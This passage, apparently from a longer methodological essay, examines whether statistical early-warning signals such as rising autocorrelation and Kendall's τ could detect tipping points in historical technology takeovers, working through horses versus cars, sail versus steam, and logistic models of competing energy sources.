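Kendall's τ summarises whether those values rise. It takes the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, subtracts the number in which it is lower, and divides by the total number of pairs. If five successive windows have autocorrelations of 0.40, 0.45, 0.43, 0.52 and 0.60, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A τ of 1 means the statistic rose at every step, and a τ near zero means it had no consistent direction.

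τ depends only on the order of the values, not their size. A rise from 0.50 to 0.54 gives the same τ of 1 as a rise from 0.50 to 0.95, provided each value is higher than the last. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* notes that τ can miss accelerating changes, which is a problem when theory predicts an accelerating rise. An analyst should therefore report the first and last values beside τ.

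Overlap between windows is a more serious problem, because it makes the usual standard error of τ too small. The formula for the variance of τ, 2(2M+5)/(9M(M−1)), assumes M independent values without a trend. With M = 21 it gives a standard error of 0.16, which would put a τ of 0.5 more than three standard errors from zero. But neighbouring windows in the example share 19 of their 20 years, and the first and last are the only two that don't overlap. If fluctuations happen to be small in the first window and large in the last, the variance within each window will tend to rise from one to the other.

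Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured how window length affects τ in 400 simulated series of 12,000 observations in which stability never changed. With windows of 5% of the series, a certain value of τ exceeded 90% of the results, but the equivalent value exceeded only 60% when windows covered half the series.

Smaller windows are recommended where there are enough data, but annual adoption records rarely have enough. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, which sampled its populations every three days, one window setting left only ten observations. With that setting, the statistics often fell as the expected threshold approached, and the paper describes these results as possibly unreliable.

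### Comparison with series that have no tipping point

A large τ can arise by chance, so the analyst needs to know how often it does. The 2012 guide fits a simple statistical model with constant properties to the detrended data, generates 1,000 artificial series from it, and computes τ for each in the same way. The p-value is the fraction of artificial series with a τ at least as large as the real one. A long window doesn't bias this comparison, because it inflates τ in the artificial series just as much.

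In the guide's example, a simulated pasture that collapsed, the rise in autocorrelation easily passed this test. With the guide's main settings, the rise in standard deviation had a p-value of 0.073, which is not significant at the conventional 5% level, even though the series had 970 observations and a known tipping point.

Other methods make the artificial series by scrambling the timing of the data while keeping the strength of each frequency, or by reshuffling blocks of consecutive observations. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as "non-trivial", particularly for records with gaps. Chen and colleagues prefer a modified Mann–Kendall test, which needs no artificial series and widens the expected spread of τ to allow for the correlation between windows.

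All of these methods make it too easy to find a warning in adoption data. They assume that without a tipping point the fluctuations would have the same statistical properties throughout, but survey error and the floor at zero both violate that assumption. A ninefold rise in sampling variance will look significant when compared with a thousand artificial series whose variance is constant.

A fairer comparison starts from a smooth Fisher–Pry curve fitted to the record. The analyst adds fluctuations with constant autocorrelation, lets their size grow as the survey formula or proportional shocks would imply, and puts a thousand of these series through the same cut, detrending and window. If many of them give as large a τ as the real record, a smooth takeover is enough to explain the result. If very few do, the comparison model would rarely produce such a trend. Chen and colleagues stress that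 a p-value of 0.1% does not mean a 99.9% chance of a transition.

In their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues suggest computing the statistics separately on the outside drivers, which for motor vehicles might include the price of fuel. If the fuel price itself has become more variable or more persistent, a similar change in sales is weak evidence about the market's stability. This check works only for drivers that don't depend on the market. The new technology's own price is poorly suited because it falls as production grows.

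All these steps involve choices, so the guide repeats its analysis with many smoothing widths and with windows from 25% to 75% of the series to check whether the result holds. The analyst should fix the main settings before seeing any results. Of the 229 empirical papers in the 2024 review, 67.8% reported that the warnings worked and 3.4% that they failed. According to the review, publication bias and knowing the outcome in advance may both have contributed.

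### How little a short series can tell

The standard error of an estimated lag-1 autocorrelation is roughly √((1−φ²)/n), where n is now the number of observations in the window. For φ = 0.5 and twenty annual values, it is √(0.75/20), or about 0.19. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 is therefore only about one standard error, even though it is a substantial loss of stability, with the half-life of a shock rising from one year to almost two.

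In practice the rise is even harder to detect, because the analyst has to estimate both the earlier value and the later one. With two separate windows of twenty years, the standard error of the difference is 0.25, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the rise about one time in five. The change in variance is no easier to detect, because variance should grow by 47%, but with twenty such observations its standard error is about 40% of its value.

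The same approximation gives the number of observations needed for an 80% chance of detection.

| Rise in φ | Observations in each of two windows | Total length if annual | Total length if monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 860 | 1,720 years | 143 years |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 195 | 390 years | 33 years |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 75 | 150 years | 13 years |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 35 | 70 years | 6 years |

These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that φ is constant within each window and that removing the trend does not make the estimates less accurate. The monthly column applies to markets where half the effect of a shock fades within a month.

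Simulations are similarly discouraging. Chen and colleagues generated 400 series of 20,000 observations each from a model that was gradually losing stability, then thinned them out. With 2,000 observations, τ still tended to be positive. With 200 or fewer, it scattered almost evenly around zero, as it would if the model were not losing stability. The test was hard because the harvest rate in the model rose only from 0.6 to 1.1, far below the 2.60 at which the collapse comes.

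A method that models the whole series at once may do better. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) reports a score of 0.895 with 200 observations and 0.972 with 1,000. The score measures how well the method separates series with rising autocorrelation from those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the method is designed for climate records with very long memory, and most annual adoption records contain far fewer than 200 observations.

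Before analysing a real record, it helps to check whether the test could detect a tipping point in a series of that length and sampling interval. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) does this for honey bees by simulating a colony at ten levels of bee mortality up to the critical one, thinning the output to different sampling intervals and lengths, and checking whether the statistics still rise across the ten levels. The same check for an adoption series could use a critical-mass model of a market, thinned to forty annual values. If the procedure finds the model's tipping point in only a fifth of the runs, then statistics that stay flat in the historical record are weak evidence against a tipping point there. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) likewise warns against treating the absence of clear signals as evidence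 that a transition is far away.

### Slow systems

More observations don't help much if the system responds slowly. Van der Bolt and colleagues tested this with four simple ecological models, each with more than one stable state, and focused on the model of an overharvested resource. They varied how fast the system responded but raised the harvesting pressure at the same pace each time. They ran each setting 100 times and analysed the last 2,500 observations before the transition.

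Every run was heading for a real tipping point. About 95% of the runs in the fastest system had a significant rise in autocorrelation or standard deviation, but only about 40% did in a system that responded at a fifth of that speed. It would take 208 years to collect 2,500 observations from monthly sales.

Speeding up the outside change had a similar effect. When the harvesting pressure rose eight times as fast, detection fell from 100% of runs to between 60% and 68%. Part of the drop came from having fewer observations before the collapse, but the warnings were harder to detect even with the same number of observations.

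Many technology markets, such as shipping and power generation, are slow in this sense. Suppose a market recovers from half of a shock in one year, and later needs almost two years to do so. According to the table, detecting this change reliably would take 390 years of annual data. It would still take about 240 years of monthly data, because most monthly values would only repeat the previous month's information.

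A slow system can also pass its tipping point and, as Van der Bolt and colleagues note, seem to be in equilibrium while it is already moving towards the other state. For example, a shipping line might keep its sailing ships at sea for years after they are no longer worth replacing. An analyst who counts the ships would then place the cut too late and treat part of the transition as the stable period before it.

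### What a series needs before the test is worth running

Du Plessis and colleagues note that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets the method's assumptions. For an adoption series, those assumptions amount to the following requirements.

1. Independent evidence, such as what happened when support ended, makes it plausible that the old state was stable and had a threshold.
2. The series measures something that can respond quickly, usually sales or use. If only the stock is available, the analyst knows how long the product lasts and whether that changed.
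3. The observations are real counts at equal intervals, with no interpolation and no rolling totals.
4. The interval is no longer than the time the market takes to recover from half of a shock.
5. There are about 400 observations before the cut if the expected rise in φ is from 0.5 to 0.7, or about 70 if it is from 0.5 to 0.9. A slow market needs a long period as well as many observations.
6. The definition of the product and the method of counting stay the same. If the figures come from a survey, the sample size is known for every date.
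7. Each observation includes at least 100 units of the newcomer, which keeps random counting error below about 10% of its share.
8. A rule that the analyst chose before looking at the curve sets the cut-off date.
9. No war, ban or sudden tax change dominates the period, and there are separate records of the main outside shocks.

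## Horses replaced by motor vehicles

The United States has the longest record of the car's spread. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) uses it to compare the number of registered cars with the number of non-farm horses and mules. By this measure, cars went from 1% of road vehicles shortly after 1900 to nearly all of them by 1930.

Good counts of carriages and wagons don't exist, so he treated each animal as one vehicle. He calculated cars' share of the total, plotted it on the log-odds scale and drew a Fisher–Pry line through it. His figures give three points on that line.

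| Year | Cars | Non-farm horses and mules | Cars' share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | just under 80,000 | 3.3 million | 2.4% | −3.7 |
| 1917 | equal numbers | equal numbers | 50% | 0 |
| 1930 | 23 million | 0.3 million | 98.7% | 4.3 |

The log-odds rise by 8.06 in 25 years, so the slope α is about 0.32 per year and the takeover time is 4.39/0.32, or about 14 years. A straight line through the first and last counts passes 1% in 1902 and 50% in 1916. That agrees well with his own dates, since he puts the halfway point at 1917 in this paper and at 1916 in a later one, *Dynamics of Change and Long Waves* (1988). (The later paper also has fewer than 2 million cars in 1920, which is hard to square with the earlier paper's figure of more than ten million motor vehicles by 1922.)

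Nakicenovic judged the fit from the plot and gave no statistic for it. The data depart most from the line near the end, when the remaining horses were probably kept more for pleasure than for transport. He also checked the result against factory output, in which cars reached 1% of new road vehicles shortly after 1900, half in 1914 and nearly all by 1924. This implies a takeover time of about 12 years.

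### What the horse and car counts measure

Treating each horse as a vehicle shifts the halfway point slightly but does not affect the slope. If every vehicle had needed two horses, the odds would double at every date, and the halfway point would come about two years earlier.

A more serious problem is that the two series don't cover the same work. The horse series includes horses that pulled goods wagons, but the car series excludes trucks. When a haulage firm sold its horses and bought a truck, the number of horses fell and the number of cars stayed the same.

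Between 1905 and 1930, the number of horses on the roads fell by 3 million, while the number of cars rose by almost 23 million. Even if all 3.3 million horses had stayed at work, cars would have made up 87% of the total by 1930. The S-curve therefore mostly reflects new traffic. It is much weaker evidence of how firmly horses held their old position, which an early-warning test needs to measure.

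Nakicenovic saw the total as growing steadily, by an average of 4.2% a year since 1850, but his own counts for 1905 and 1930 imply growth of about 8% a year over that period. He warned that the rough horse figures made his interpretation "by no means conclusive".

### Streets, private travel and farms

Horses lost different kinds of work at different times, though the popular story combines these takeovers into one. Electric trams replaced horses on the street railways mostly during the 1890s, when the country had at most a few thousand cars. Horse-drawn wagons still carried nearly all freight within cities, including goods going to and from railway stations and harbours. Trucks took over that work later.

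Of the work horses did, cars took over private travel, and the best measure of this change is factory output of buggies compared with cars. Horse-drawn buggies and carriages did the same job as early cars, and many early cars looked like them, with large spoked wheels and wooden bodies.

Horses lasted much longer on farms. About 22 million draft animals worked there in 1905, nearly seven times as many as on the roads. By 1910 farms had more than 24 million horses and mules, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, so their number was still growing as cars spread. Hardly any farmers had a tractor before the late 1910s.

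Early tractors could do only some of a farm's jobs. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, describe a long intermediate stage in which farmers kept both horses and a tractor. Tractors did not outnumber horses and mules until 1954, a date that Southeast AgNet's *Ag Hall of Fame* (2025) calls "the tipping point in U.S. agriculture".

One tractor can replace several animals, so tractors may have taken over most of the work long before they equaled the animals in number, and the point where the counts cross isn't the tipping point. Olmstead and Rhode treat the shift as a decision about when to replace capital, and conclude that it came far sooner than historians had generally thought. A farmer who owns a healthy horse may keep it for years after deciding never to raise or buy another. An analyst who counts the animals will therefore date the change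 too late, as with the sailing ships in the previous section.

### Did horses vanish in fifteen years?

RethinkX (2024), a research group that predicts rapid disruption by new technologies, claims that Americans went from essentially all horse-powered travel to all car-powered travel in 15 years. It counts 200,000 cars and 20 million horses in 1908, and 13 million cars and 18 million horses in 1923. By these figures, the number of horses fell by only a tenth.

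The claim is about miles travelled, and RethinkX assumes that a car covered six or seven times as far each year as a horse. On that assumption, cars' share of vehicle miles rose from about 6% to just over 80% in 15 years. The odds grew 72-fold, and any constant multiplier would give the same growth. The slope is therefore 0.29 per year and the takeover time about 15 years, close to the 14 years from the non-farm counts.

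Fifteen years is thus a fair estimate of how long cars took to replace horses on the road, but the shares are doubtful. Nakicenovic reports that in the 1930s a horse-drawn vehicle covered 10 to 20 miles a day and a motor vehicle 35 or more. Assuming 15 miles for horse-drawn vehicles and 35 for cars, the cars' share in 1923 would be 63%. But most of the 18 million horses pulled ploughs on farms, so leaving them out would push the share back up.

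RethinkX also says it starts its fifteen years in 1908 because Ford's assembly line began that year. But 1908 was the year Ford introduced the Model T, its first cheap car for a mass market. Nakicenovic dates the moving assembly line to 1914, when American factories were already making about as many cars as horse-drawn vehicles. So the assembly line can't have started the takeover, though it may have helped to finish it.

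Horses declined more slowly and less evenly. Off the farm, the number of horses and mules fell by about 90% in the 25 years to 1930. On farms, the number was still rising in 1910, and horses and mules still outnumbered tractors into the 1950s. The historian Thomas Kinney called the change from carriages to cars a "messy, indistinct overlap of several decades", in a passage that opens *Adapting to the emergence of the automobile*, a study of a Manchester coachbuilder between 1896 and 1939.

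### Why the fast phase came so late

Karl Benz built a working petrol car in the 1880s, but the United States had only 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900.

In *The dynamics of transitions in socio-technical systems*, Geels (2005) argues that the car, like other new technologies, first survived in niches rather than replacing the horse directly. A niche is a small market where users accept a product's faults because it offers something they can't get elsewhere. Early cars were too expensive and unreliable for most of the horse's daily work. Electric cars found a niche in short trips around town, and petrol cars in racing and touring the countryside. Meanwhile, electric trams and bicycles were getting people used to faster travel and to treating streets mainly as routes for traffic.

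Different types of car could succeed in different niches rather than compete for the whole market. Around 1900 the industry expected steam, electric and petrol vehicles all to have a future, according to IEEE's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025), and wealthy motorists often owned more than one type. Petrol cars were noisy and smelly, and the driver had to start them with a hand crank. Steam cars needed time to warm up, and electric cars had a short range.

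IEEE attributes the dominance of petrol cars from the 1910s to the appeal of touring, Ford's cheap mass production and improvements to the cars, above all the electric self-starter, which replaced the crank. American makers had largely given up steam cars by 1904, well before large-scale production made petrol cars cheaper. Electric cars survived in some cities until about the end of the First World War. Higher sales may have helped petrol cars beat electric cars by lowering costs, which raised sales further, but this feedback does not explain the defeat of steam.

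The comparison of horses with cars can't show the competition among the three types of car because it counts them together. The important change for horses in 1900 was that one type was becoming good enough for ordinary travel, and a few thousand sales to rich enthusiasts were poor evidence of that.

### Smooth or tipping?

Under the critical-mass equation, with any fixed threshold below 2.4%, cars would have taken at least eight times as long to go from 2.4% to 50% as from 50% to 98.7%. The two stretches actually took about 12 and 13 years.

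The years before 1905 also provide evidence against a critical mass, which should have made growth slowest when cars were rarest. The number of cars grew roughly tenfold between 1900 and 1905. If the number of horses was fairly steady, the log-odds rose by about 0.46 a year, faster than the later average of 0.32. Changing conditions could in principle have hidden a slow start, but cars were getting cheaper and better, which should have made later growth even faster.

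But counts of vehicles in use can make a sudden change look gradual. In Nakicenovic's example, American law required emission controls from a fixed date, so the share of new cars that had them jumped from almost none to almost all. Their share of all cars on the road still took about ten years to rise from 1% to half. The horse counts could hide a similar jump. Factory output doesn't have this problem, and it also gives a takeover time of about 12 years, so manufacturers and their customers did not switch all at once.

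Roads are the most obvious source of reinforcing feedback, because more cars create demand for better roads, which make cars more useful. This feedback may well have existed, but the takeover did not depend on a burst of road building. In 1905, when there were 3.3 million non-farm horses and fewer than 80,000 motor vehicles, 8% of American roads already had a hard surface. These roads had been built for horses. During the 1910s and 1920s, when cars took over, the surfaced share grew more slowly than its long-term trend, and it did not reach half until the 1940s.

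The most convincing test would be a reversal of conditions, but cars did not become expensive again in the 1920s, so nobody can know whether Americans would have gone back to horses. Rich countries also did not settle into two groups, one with cars and one with horses. France and Germany, which made fewer motor vehicles than the United States in 1900, motorised later.

There is little evidence of a threshold on farms. A farmer could buy a tractor for ploughing without waiting for neighbours to do the same, and could keep horses for other jobs, so each farm could change gradually.

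Overall, the evidence fits an account in which motor vehicles gained an advantage over horses, which then grew as the vehicles improved. It doesn't rule out a critical mass in particular places, such as a town that needed enough motorists to support a garage. Boulton and colleagues say that the switch "seemingly" passed a tipping point, and the national record gives little reason to make that claim more confidently.

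### Could the fluctuations have given a warning?

If the newcomer's advantage did turn positive, theory still predicts some critical slowing down, but only while the newcomer's share was close to zero. The American car was at that stage in the 1890s.

Nakicenovic did not test for rising variance or autocorrelation, and his data could not support a useful test. He calls the horse figures inaccurate and unevenly spaced, and says nobody can reconstruct their annual fluctuations from the available records.

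The car figures are annual but start too late. They begin with four vehicles in 1895, 16 in 1896 and 90 in 1897. If the analyst cuts the series when cars pass 1% of road vehicles, in about 1902, there are only seven values before the cut, and the first three are below the minimum of 100 units suggested in the previous section. Reliably detecting even a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.9 would take about 70 values.

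The record of horses goes back further, but a count every five years from 1850 to 1900 would provide only eleven values. Suppose the horse market at first recovered from half of a shock in one year, and later took two years to do so. At five-year intervals, autocorrelation would rise from 0.03 to 0.18. The standard error of an estimate from all eleven values is about 0.3, which is too large to detect that rise, and splitting the record into an earlier and a later part would make the error larger.

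Extending the record to 1917 would only add observations from the takeover itself, which the test has to exclude. With the earlier data, a flat result would not be evidence against slowing down, and a rising one could easily be due to chance.

Weekly auction prices for carriage horses, if enough survive from the 1880s and 1890s, would be better data than the number of living horses because prices respond to a shock much faster. The analyst would still have to separate the car's effect from that of the electric tram, which was replacing streetcar horses in the same years. The British army bought large numbers of American horses and mules for the Boer War of 1899–1902, so prices may have become more volatile just before the cut for reasons unrelated to cars.

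## Sail replaced by steam, and one fuel by another

Records of ships are much better than records of horses because governments registered merchant vessels and measured their capacity in tons. *The Automotive Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1985) used such records to follow the American merchant fleet from 1789. Steamships made up 1% of the tonnage in 1819, sailing ships kept the majority until the 1880s, and steamships made up more than 90% by the 1920s.

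He concluded that steam needed more than 80 years to replace half of the older technology. He measured from 1% to 50%, which on a Fisher–Pry curve takes slightly longer than going from 10% to 90% (4.6/α against 4.4/α). But 80 years is a round figure he used for both ships and energy. His dates for the fleet alone, 1% in 1819 and 90% in the 1920s, give a takeover time (10% to 90%) of about 65 to 70 years.

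Britain, which owned about a third of the world's merchant tonnage, switched from sail to steam faster. Sarah Palmer lists Britain's sailing ships and steamers for every year from 1850 to 1914 in *Change and Adaptation in Maritime History*, a collection edited by Fischer and Panting (1985).

| Year | Sail (million tons) | Steam (million tons) | Steam's share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 3.40 | 0.17 | 4.7% | −3.0 |
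| 1860 | 4.20 | 0.45 | 9.7% | −2.2 |
| 1870 | 4.58 | 1.11 | 19.6% | −1.4 |
| 1880 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 41.4% | −0.3 |
| 1890 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 63.2% | 0.5 |
| 1900 | 2.10 | 7.21 | 77.5% | 1.2 |
| 1910 | 1.11 | 10.44 | 90.4% | 2.2 |

Steam passed 10% in 1861, half in 1883 and 90% in 1910, so the takeover time was 49 years. The log-odds rose by 0.7 to 1.1 in every decade, so they followed a nearly straight line.

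Tonnage understates the work steamers did, because they made more voyages than sailing ships. Palmer gives the conventional estimate that one ton of steam equalled three tons of sail. This ratio is plausible, since *From Sail to Steam* (2025) estimates that steam cut journey times to Barcelona by roughly 61–70%, enough for about three voyages instead of one, ignoring time in port. Counting each steam ton three times moves the British halfway point from 1883 to 1872 but leaves the slope unchanged.

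### Why steam won the short routes first

A steamer had to carry its coal, which took up space that could have held paying cargo. The economic historian Knick Harley, in the same collection, argues that steam took over slowly because this handicap shrank gradually. In the late 1850s, a marine engine burned about five pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. By 1890, engines that used the same steam three times, at falling pressures, burned 1.5 pounds.

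Suppose a steamer has a 500-horsepower engine, travels at eight miles an hour and can hold 2,000 tons of coal and cargo together.

| Length of voyage | Room for cargo, engine of the late 1850s | Room for cargo, engine of 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 miles | 1,930 tons | 1,979 tons |
| 3,000 miles | 1,581 tons | 1,874 tons |
| 10,000 miles | 605 tons | 1,581 tons |

The new engine made little difference over 500 miles, but over 10,000 miles it left as much room for cargo as the old engine did over 3,000. Stopping for coal on the way helped little, because British coal was competitive in most of the world's ports and shipping it there cost money.

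Sailing ships had no such handicap, so steam replaced sail on each route only when its engines became economical enough for that distance. Harley gives approximate dates at which steam could compete for bulk cargo.

| Date | Route | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 miles |
| 1865 | Mediterranean fruit and cotton | up to 3,000 miles |
| 1870 | North Atlantic grain | 3,000 miles |
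| 1875 | New Orleans cotton | 5,000 miles |
| 1880 | Calcutta, by the Suez Canal | 8,200 miles |
| 1895 | American west coast, grain and ore | 13,500 miles |

After 1895, sailing ships still carried most of the cargo on the longest routes until the First World War. Kaukiainen (2004) writes in *Coal and Canvas* that the gains from steam also depended on a country's wages and the cost of capital, so two countries could switch at different times on similar routes.

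The big exception to this gradual advance was the opening of the Suez Canal at the end of 1869, which cut the voyage from Britain to Bombay from about 11,500 miles to 6,200. Sailing ships could not use the canal in practice, so steamers could suddenly compete on a voyage twice as long as before. A five-year boom in steamer construction followed, but sailing ships made up about a third of the tonnage arriving in Britain from Bombay and Sind throughout the 1870s.

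Sailing ships stayed in use partly because their owners had already paid for them. The vessel itself made up about a third of the long-run cost of shipping, so the owner of an old ship could accept freight rates a third below the full cost of a voyage and still do better than by leaving the ship idle. Since a ship lasted about twenty years, steam could be the better investment on a route long before most ships there were steamers.

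### Did competition from steam improve sailing ships?

Sailing ships improved a great deal during the nineteenth century, and many writers on innovation have credited competition from steam. They call it the "sailing ship effect" when an old technology improves in response to a new one that threatens to replace it. If the effect is real, it is a damping feedback that could keep the old technology dominant for longer.

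Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, reviewed the maritime history and quantitative evidence and found no such effect in sailing ships, the case it is named after. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, did a new statistical analysis and reached the opposite conclusion.

It is hard to show that sail improved because of steam. Freight rates for grain carried by sail from San Francisco fell by an average of 4.3% a year between 1873 and 1890. Harley attributes 1.2 percentage points of this to cheaper ships, 0.9 to larger ships and 0.4 to smaller crews. Ships became cheaper mainly because the costs of iron, steel and shipbuilding fell, and crews shrank partly because wire rope and better rigging saved labour. Owners of sailing ships would have wanted these savings whether or not steamers existed. Steam may still have helped indirectly, since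 orders for steamers gave British yards much of their practice in building metal hulls.

Mendonça later returned to the question with a different method in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022). The paper used yearly data from 1865 to 1914 to test whether changes in the average size of British sailing ships helped to predict changes in the average size of steamers, or the reverse. A standard linear test found no influence in either direction. Sorting the data into five states and modelling the moves between them did produce evidence that one technology followed the other.

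Fifty annual values give only about ten for each state, so this evidence is weak. Average size is also a doubtful measure of progress. Palmer's figures imply that the average British sailing ship grew from 189 tons in 1865 to 231 in 1894, then shrank to 97 by 1914. Shipbuilders could still build large sailing ships, but owners had probably sold many of the big ones abroad and kept small coastal vessels.

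### From two competitors to five

Energy needs a more complicated model because several fuels share the market. Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic developed one in the late 1970s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, in the same project as Peterka and Fleck. They treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for shares of primary energy, measured before power stations and refineries convert it.

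In their model, every fuel except one follows its own straight line on the log-odds scale,

ln(fᵢ/(1−fᵢ)) = αᵢt + βᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of fuel i, αᵢ is the slope of its line and βᵢ sets its height. The slope is positive for a growing fuel and negative for a declining one. If all the fuels followed such lines, their shares would not add up to 100%. The model therefore gives the remainder to the oldest fuel that is still growing.

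Suppose wood has 20% of the market and is declining, while oil has 10% and gas has 2%, and both are growing. Coal gets the remaining 68%. If the lines put wood at 12%, oil at 22% and gas at 4% ten years later, coal gets 62%. Its share has peaked because oil and gas are now gaining more than wood is losing.

At some point in the model, coal has to start its own downward line, and oil's share becomes the remainder. Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose this point by a rule about the curvature of coal's log-odds, which they based on past substitutions and not on a theory of why fuels decline. After that point, newer fuels have no effect on coal's share in the model.

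Marchetti and Nakicenovic applied the model to about 300 cases, from the whole world to the power stations of a single country, and reported that it consistently fit the data well. Worldwide, a new energy source took about 100 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the energy supply, a takeover time of 96 years. They wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock", since wars and slumps disturbed the shares only temporarily.

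Their most impressive check used world data from 1900 to 1920 alone. Projected fifty years forward, the curves stayed close to the actual shares, with an error of about seven percentage points for gas. Peterka and Fleck report a similar check in reverse, in which Peterka's version of the model reconstructed earlier shares from 1945–1971 data. But the researchers already knew the whole record when they designed the model, so neither check was a real forecast.

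The data for wood were also so smooth that Marchetti and Nakicenovic suspected statisticians had estimated them artificially. They repeated the analysis without wood and got nearly the same results for the other fuels. This supports the long trends but doesn't restore the missing fluctuations.

### What became of the forecasts

The model's predictions for the next fifty years were bold, and most of those years have passed. The outcomes below are rounded because statisticians convert nuclear and solar electricity into primary energy in different ways.

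| Forecast from the late 1970s | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The world phases out coal relatively quickly | Coal still supplied about a quarter of primary energy in the early 2020s, much as in the mid-1970s |
| Gas becomes the world's dominant source | Gas supplied a little under a quarter, behind oil and coal |
| Nuclear power supplies 6% of the world's energy in 2000 | About right, but its share later fell |
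| Solar power and fusion remain negligible for fifty years | Solar supplied a few percent by the early 2020s, and fusion none |
| Oil almost disappears from West Germany by 2000 | Oil was reunited Germany's largest source of energy in 2000 |

The forecasts for coal, gas and German oil were far off. The nuclear power forecast was close, but its growth rate came partly from lists of planned power stations, so it is a poor test of the logistic model.

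Part of the trouble was that fuels grew more slowly at higher shares than their early growth suggested. If a new source takes 100 years to go from 1% to 50%, it should need about 24 years to go from 10% to 25%. Vaclav Smil, an energy historian quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *Unsubstantiated promises*, puts the actual time at almost exactly 30 years for oil and about 40 for gas. Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew that new fuels often slow after an early burst and warned that gas tends to keep its fast pace up to a share of about 10%, which made its later growth particularly hard to predict.

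The model also did not allow for a declining fuel to recover, but coal's share of world energy rose between 2000 and the early 2010s, largely because China's economy grew quickly. Coal's world share can rise this way even if its share falls in every country. Suppose one country uses 80 units of energy, 20% of it from coal, and another uses 20 units, 70% of it from coal. Coal's combined share is 30%. If the second country grows to 120 units, while coal's share falls to 15% in the first country and 65% in the second, the combined share rises to 45%.

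The world total is therefore a poor guide to whether fuels are tipping. It depends on which economies grow as well as on which fuels people choose, and the model treated both as a single competition.

### Why a fuel can lose share while its use grows

The amount of a fuel that people burn is its share multiplied by total energy use. If total use grows at rate g and the fuel's share follows a logistic decline with speed α, the amount burned grows at

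g − α(1−f).

Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that world energy use grew by about 2.2% a year until the Second World War. With their 100-year time constant, α is about 0.046. At that growth rate, the amount burned of a declining fuel keeps rising until its share of the market has fallen to about 52%, when the share is shrinking by 0.046 × 0.48 = 0.022, or 2.2%, a year. A fuel can therefore go from 70% of the market to 55% while its sales rise every year.

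The same thing happened to coal, at a lower share. Between the early 2010s and 2023, coal fell from about 30% of world energy to a little over a quarter, yet the world burned more coal in 2023 than ever before, because total energy use grew faster than coal's share shrank.

Sailing ships had a similar period of growth. British sailing tonnage rose by 45% between 1850 and 1865, even though steam's share tripled. Total tonnage then stopped growing for several years, and the sailing fleet began to shrink.

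Steamers even created work for sailing ships, which carried coal to distant ports where steamers refuelled. *The Collier Problem* quotes an estimate that the P&O line needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamships. Someone who looked only at sailing tonnage in the early 1860s would have seen a healthy, growing industry.

### Smooth totals and local thresholds

The British shipping record gives good reasons to call steam's takeover from sail smooth. The Suez Canal produced a temporary burst. The log-odds of steam's share rose by 0.07 a year in the five years before the canal opened in 1869, by 0.17 a year in the next five, and by 0.06 a year in the five after that. A permanent change in conditions could produce this pattern by moving some routes to steam while the rest kept switching at their old pace. If steam had passed a fixed critical mass, its log-odds should have kept rising faster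 as its share grew.

Shipowners also went back to sail when it was profitable. British sailing tonnage rose by 5% between 1890 and 1892, when steamships already made up more than 60% of the fleet. Harley explains that earnings on voyages to the American west coast stayed high enough to justify new sailing ships at least until the 1890s. Investors would be unlikely to have ordered more sailing ships if the whole industry had tipped to steam.

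Individual routes may still have had thresholds. Large steamers could carry cargo more cheaply, but only if ports loaded and unloaded them quickly. Harley estimated that on a typical voyage to the River Plate, doubling a ship's size without faster loading would have raised the cost per ton. A port that received few large steamers had little reason to build better docks, and owners had little reason to send large steamers to a port without them. That feedback could have kept two similar ports in different states for years, one with better docks and many large steamers, the other with poor docks and few.

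A smooth national curve could easily hide such local jumps. If ten routes of equal size each switched from sail to steam within two years, with one starting every five years, the whole fleet would take about half a century to switch, and steam's share would never rise by more than ten percentage points in five years. To find the thresholds, a historian would need records of the ships on each route, and would look for routes that switched abruptly and stayed with steam when coal became expensive again. Bombay does not look like such a case, since so many sailing ships kept trading there after the canal opened.

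In Germany, oil stayed at about 1% of energy use for half a century, jumped to 3% in the 1930s and took over rapidly after 1945. Marchetti and Nakicenovic suspect that the jump had to do with preparation for war. The sudden growth fits the idea of a critical mass, but the decades at 1% don't, because a product below its critical mass should lose share. Oil probably had a secure niche until conditions changed.

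The German occupation delayed France's shift between fuels by about five years, and the fuels' market shares then resumed their earlier course without making up the lost time. This suggests that growth depended partly on what each fuel industry had already built, because a market that simply followed outside prices would have caught up with its old trend. This dependence is a reinforcing feedback, but ordinary Fisher–Pry growth has the same feedback without any threshold.

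Gas is more likely to have had local thresholds. Marchetti and Nakicenovic suggest that it grew fast at first because it could use pipes already laid for other gas, and only the long-distance pipelines were missing. A town could switch almost at once when a pipeline reached it, while the national share rose gradually. But a sudden switch caused by a new pipeline need not follow any loss of stability.

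### Could annual records have shown slowing down?

The British table begins too late for a fair test, because steam already had almost 5% of the tonnage in 1850. The American record has about thirty annual values before steam reached 1%, fewer than half the seventy needed to detect a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.9. Both records also count ships in use, so their autocorrelation mainly reflects how long ships lasted.

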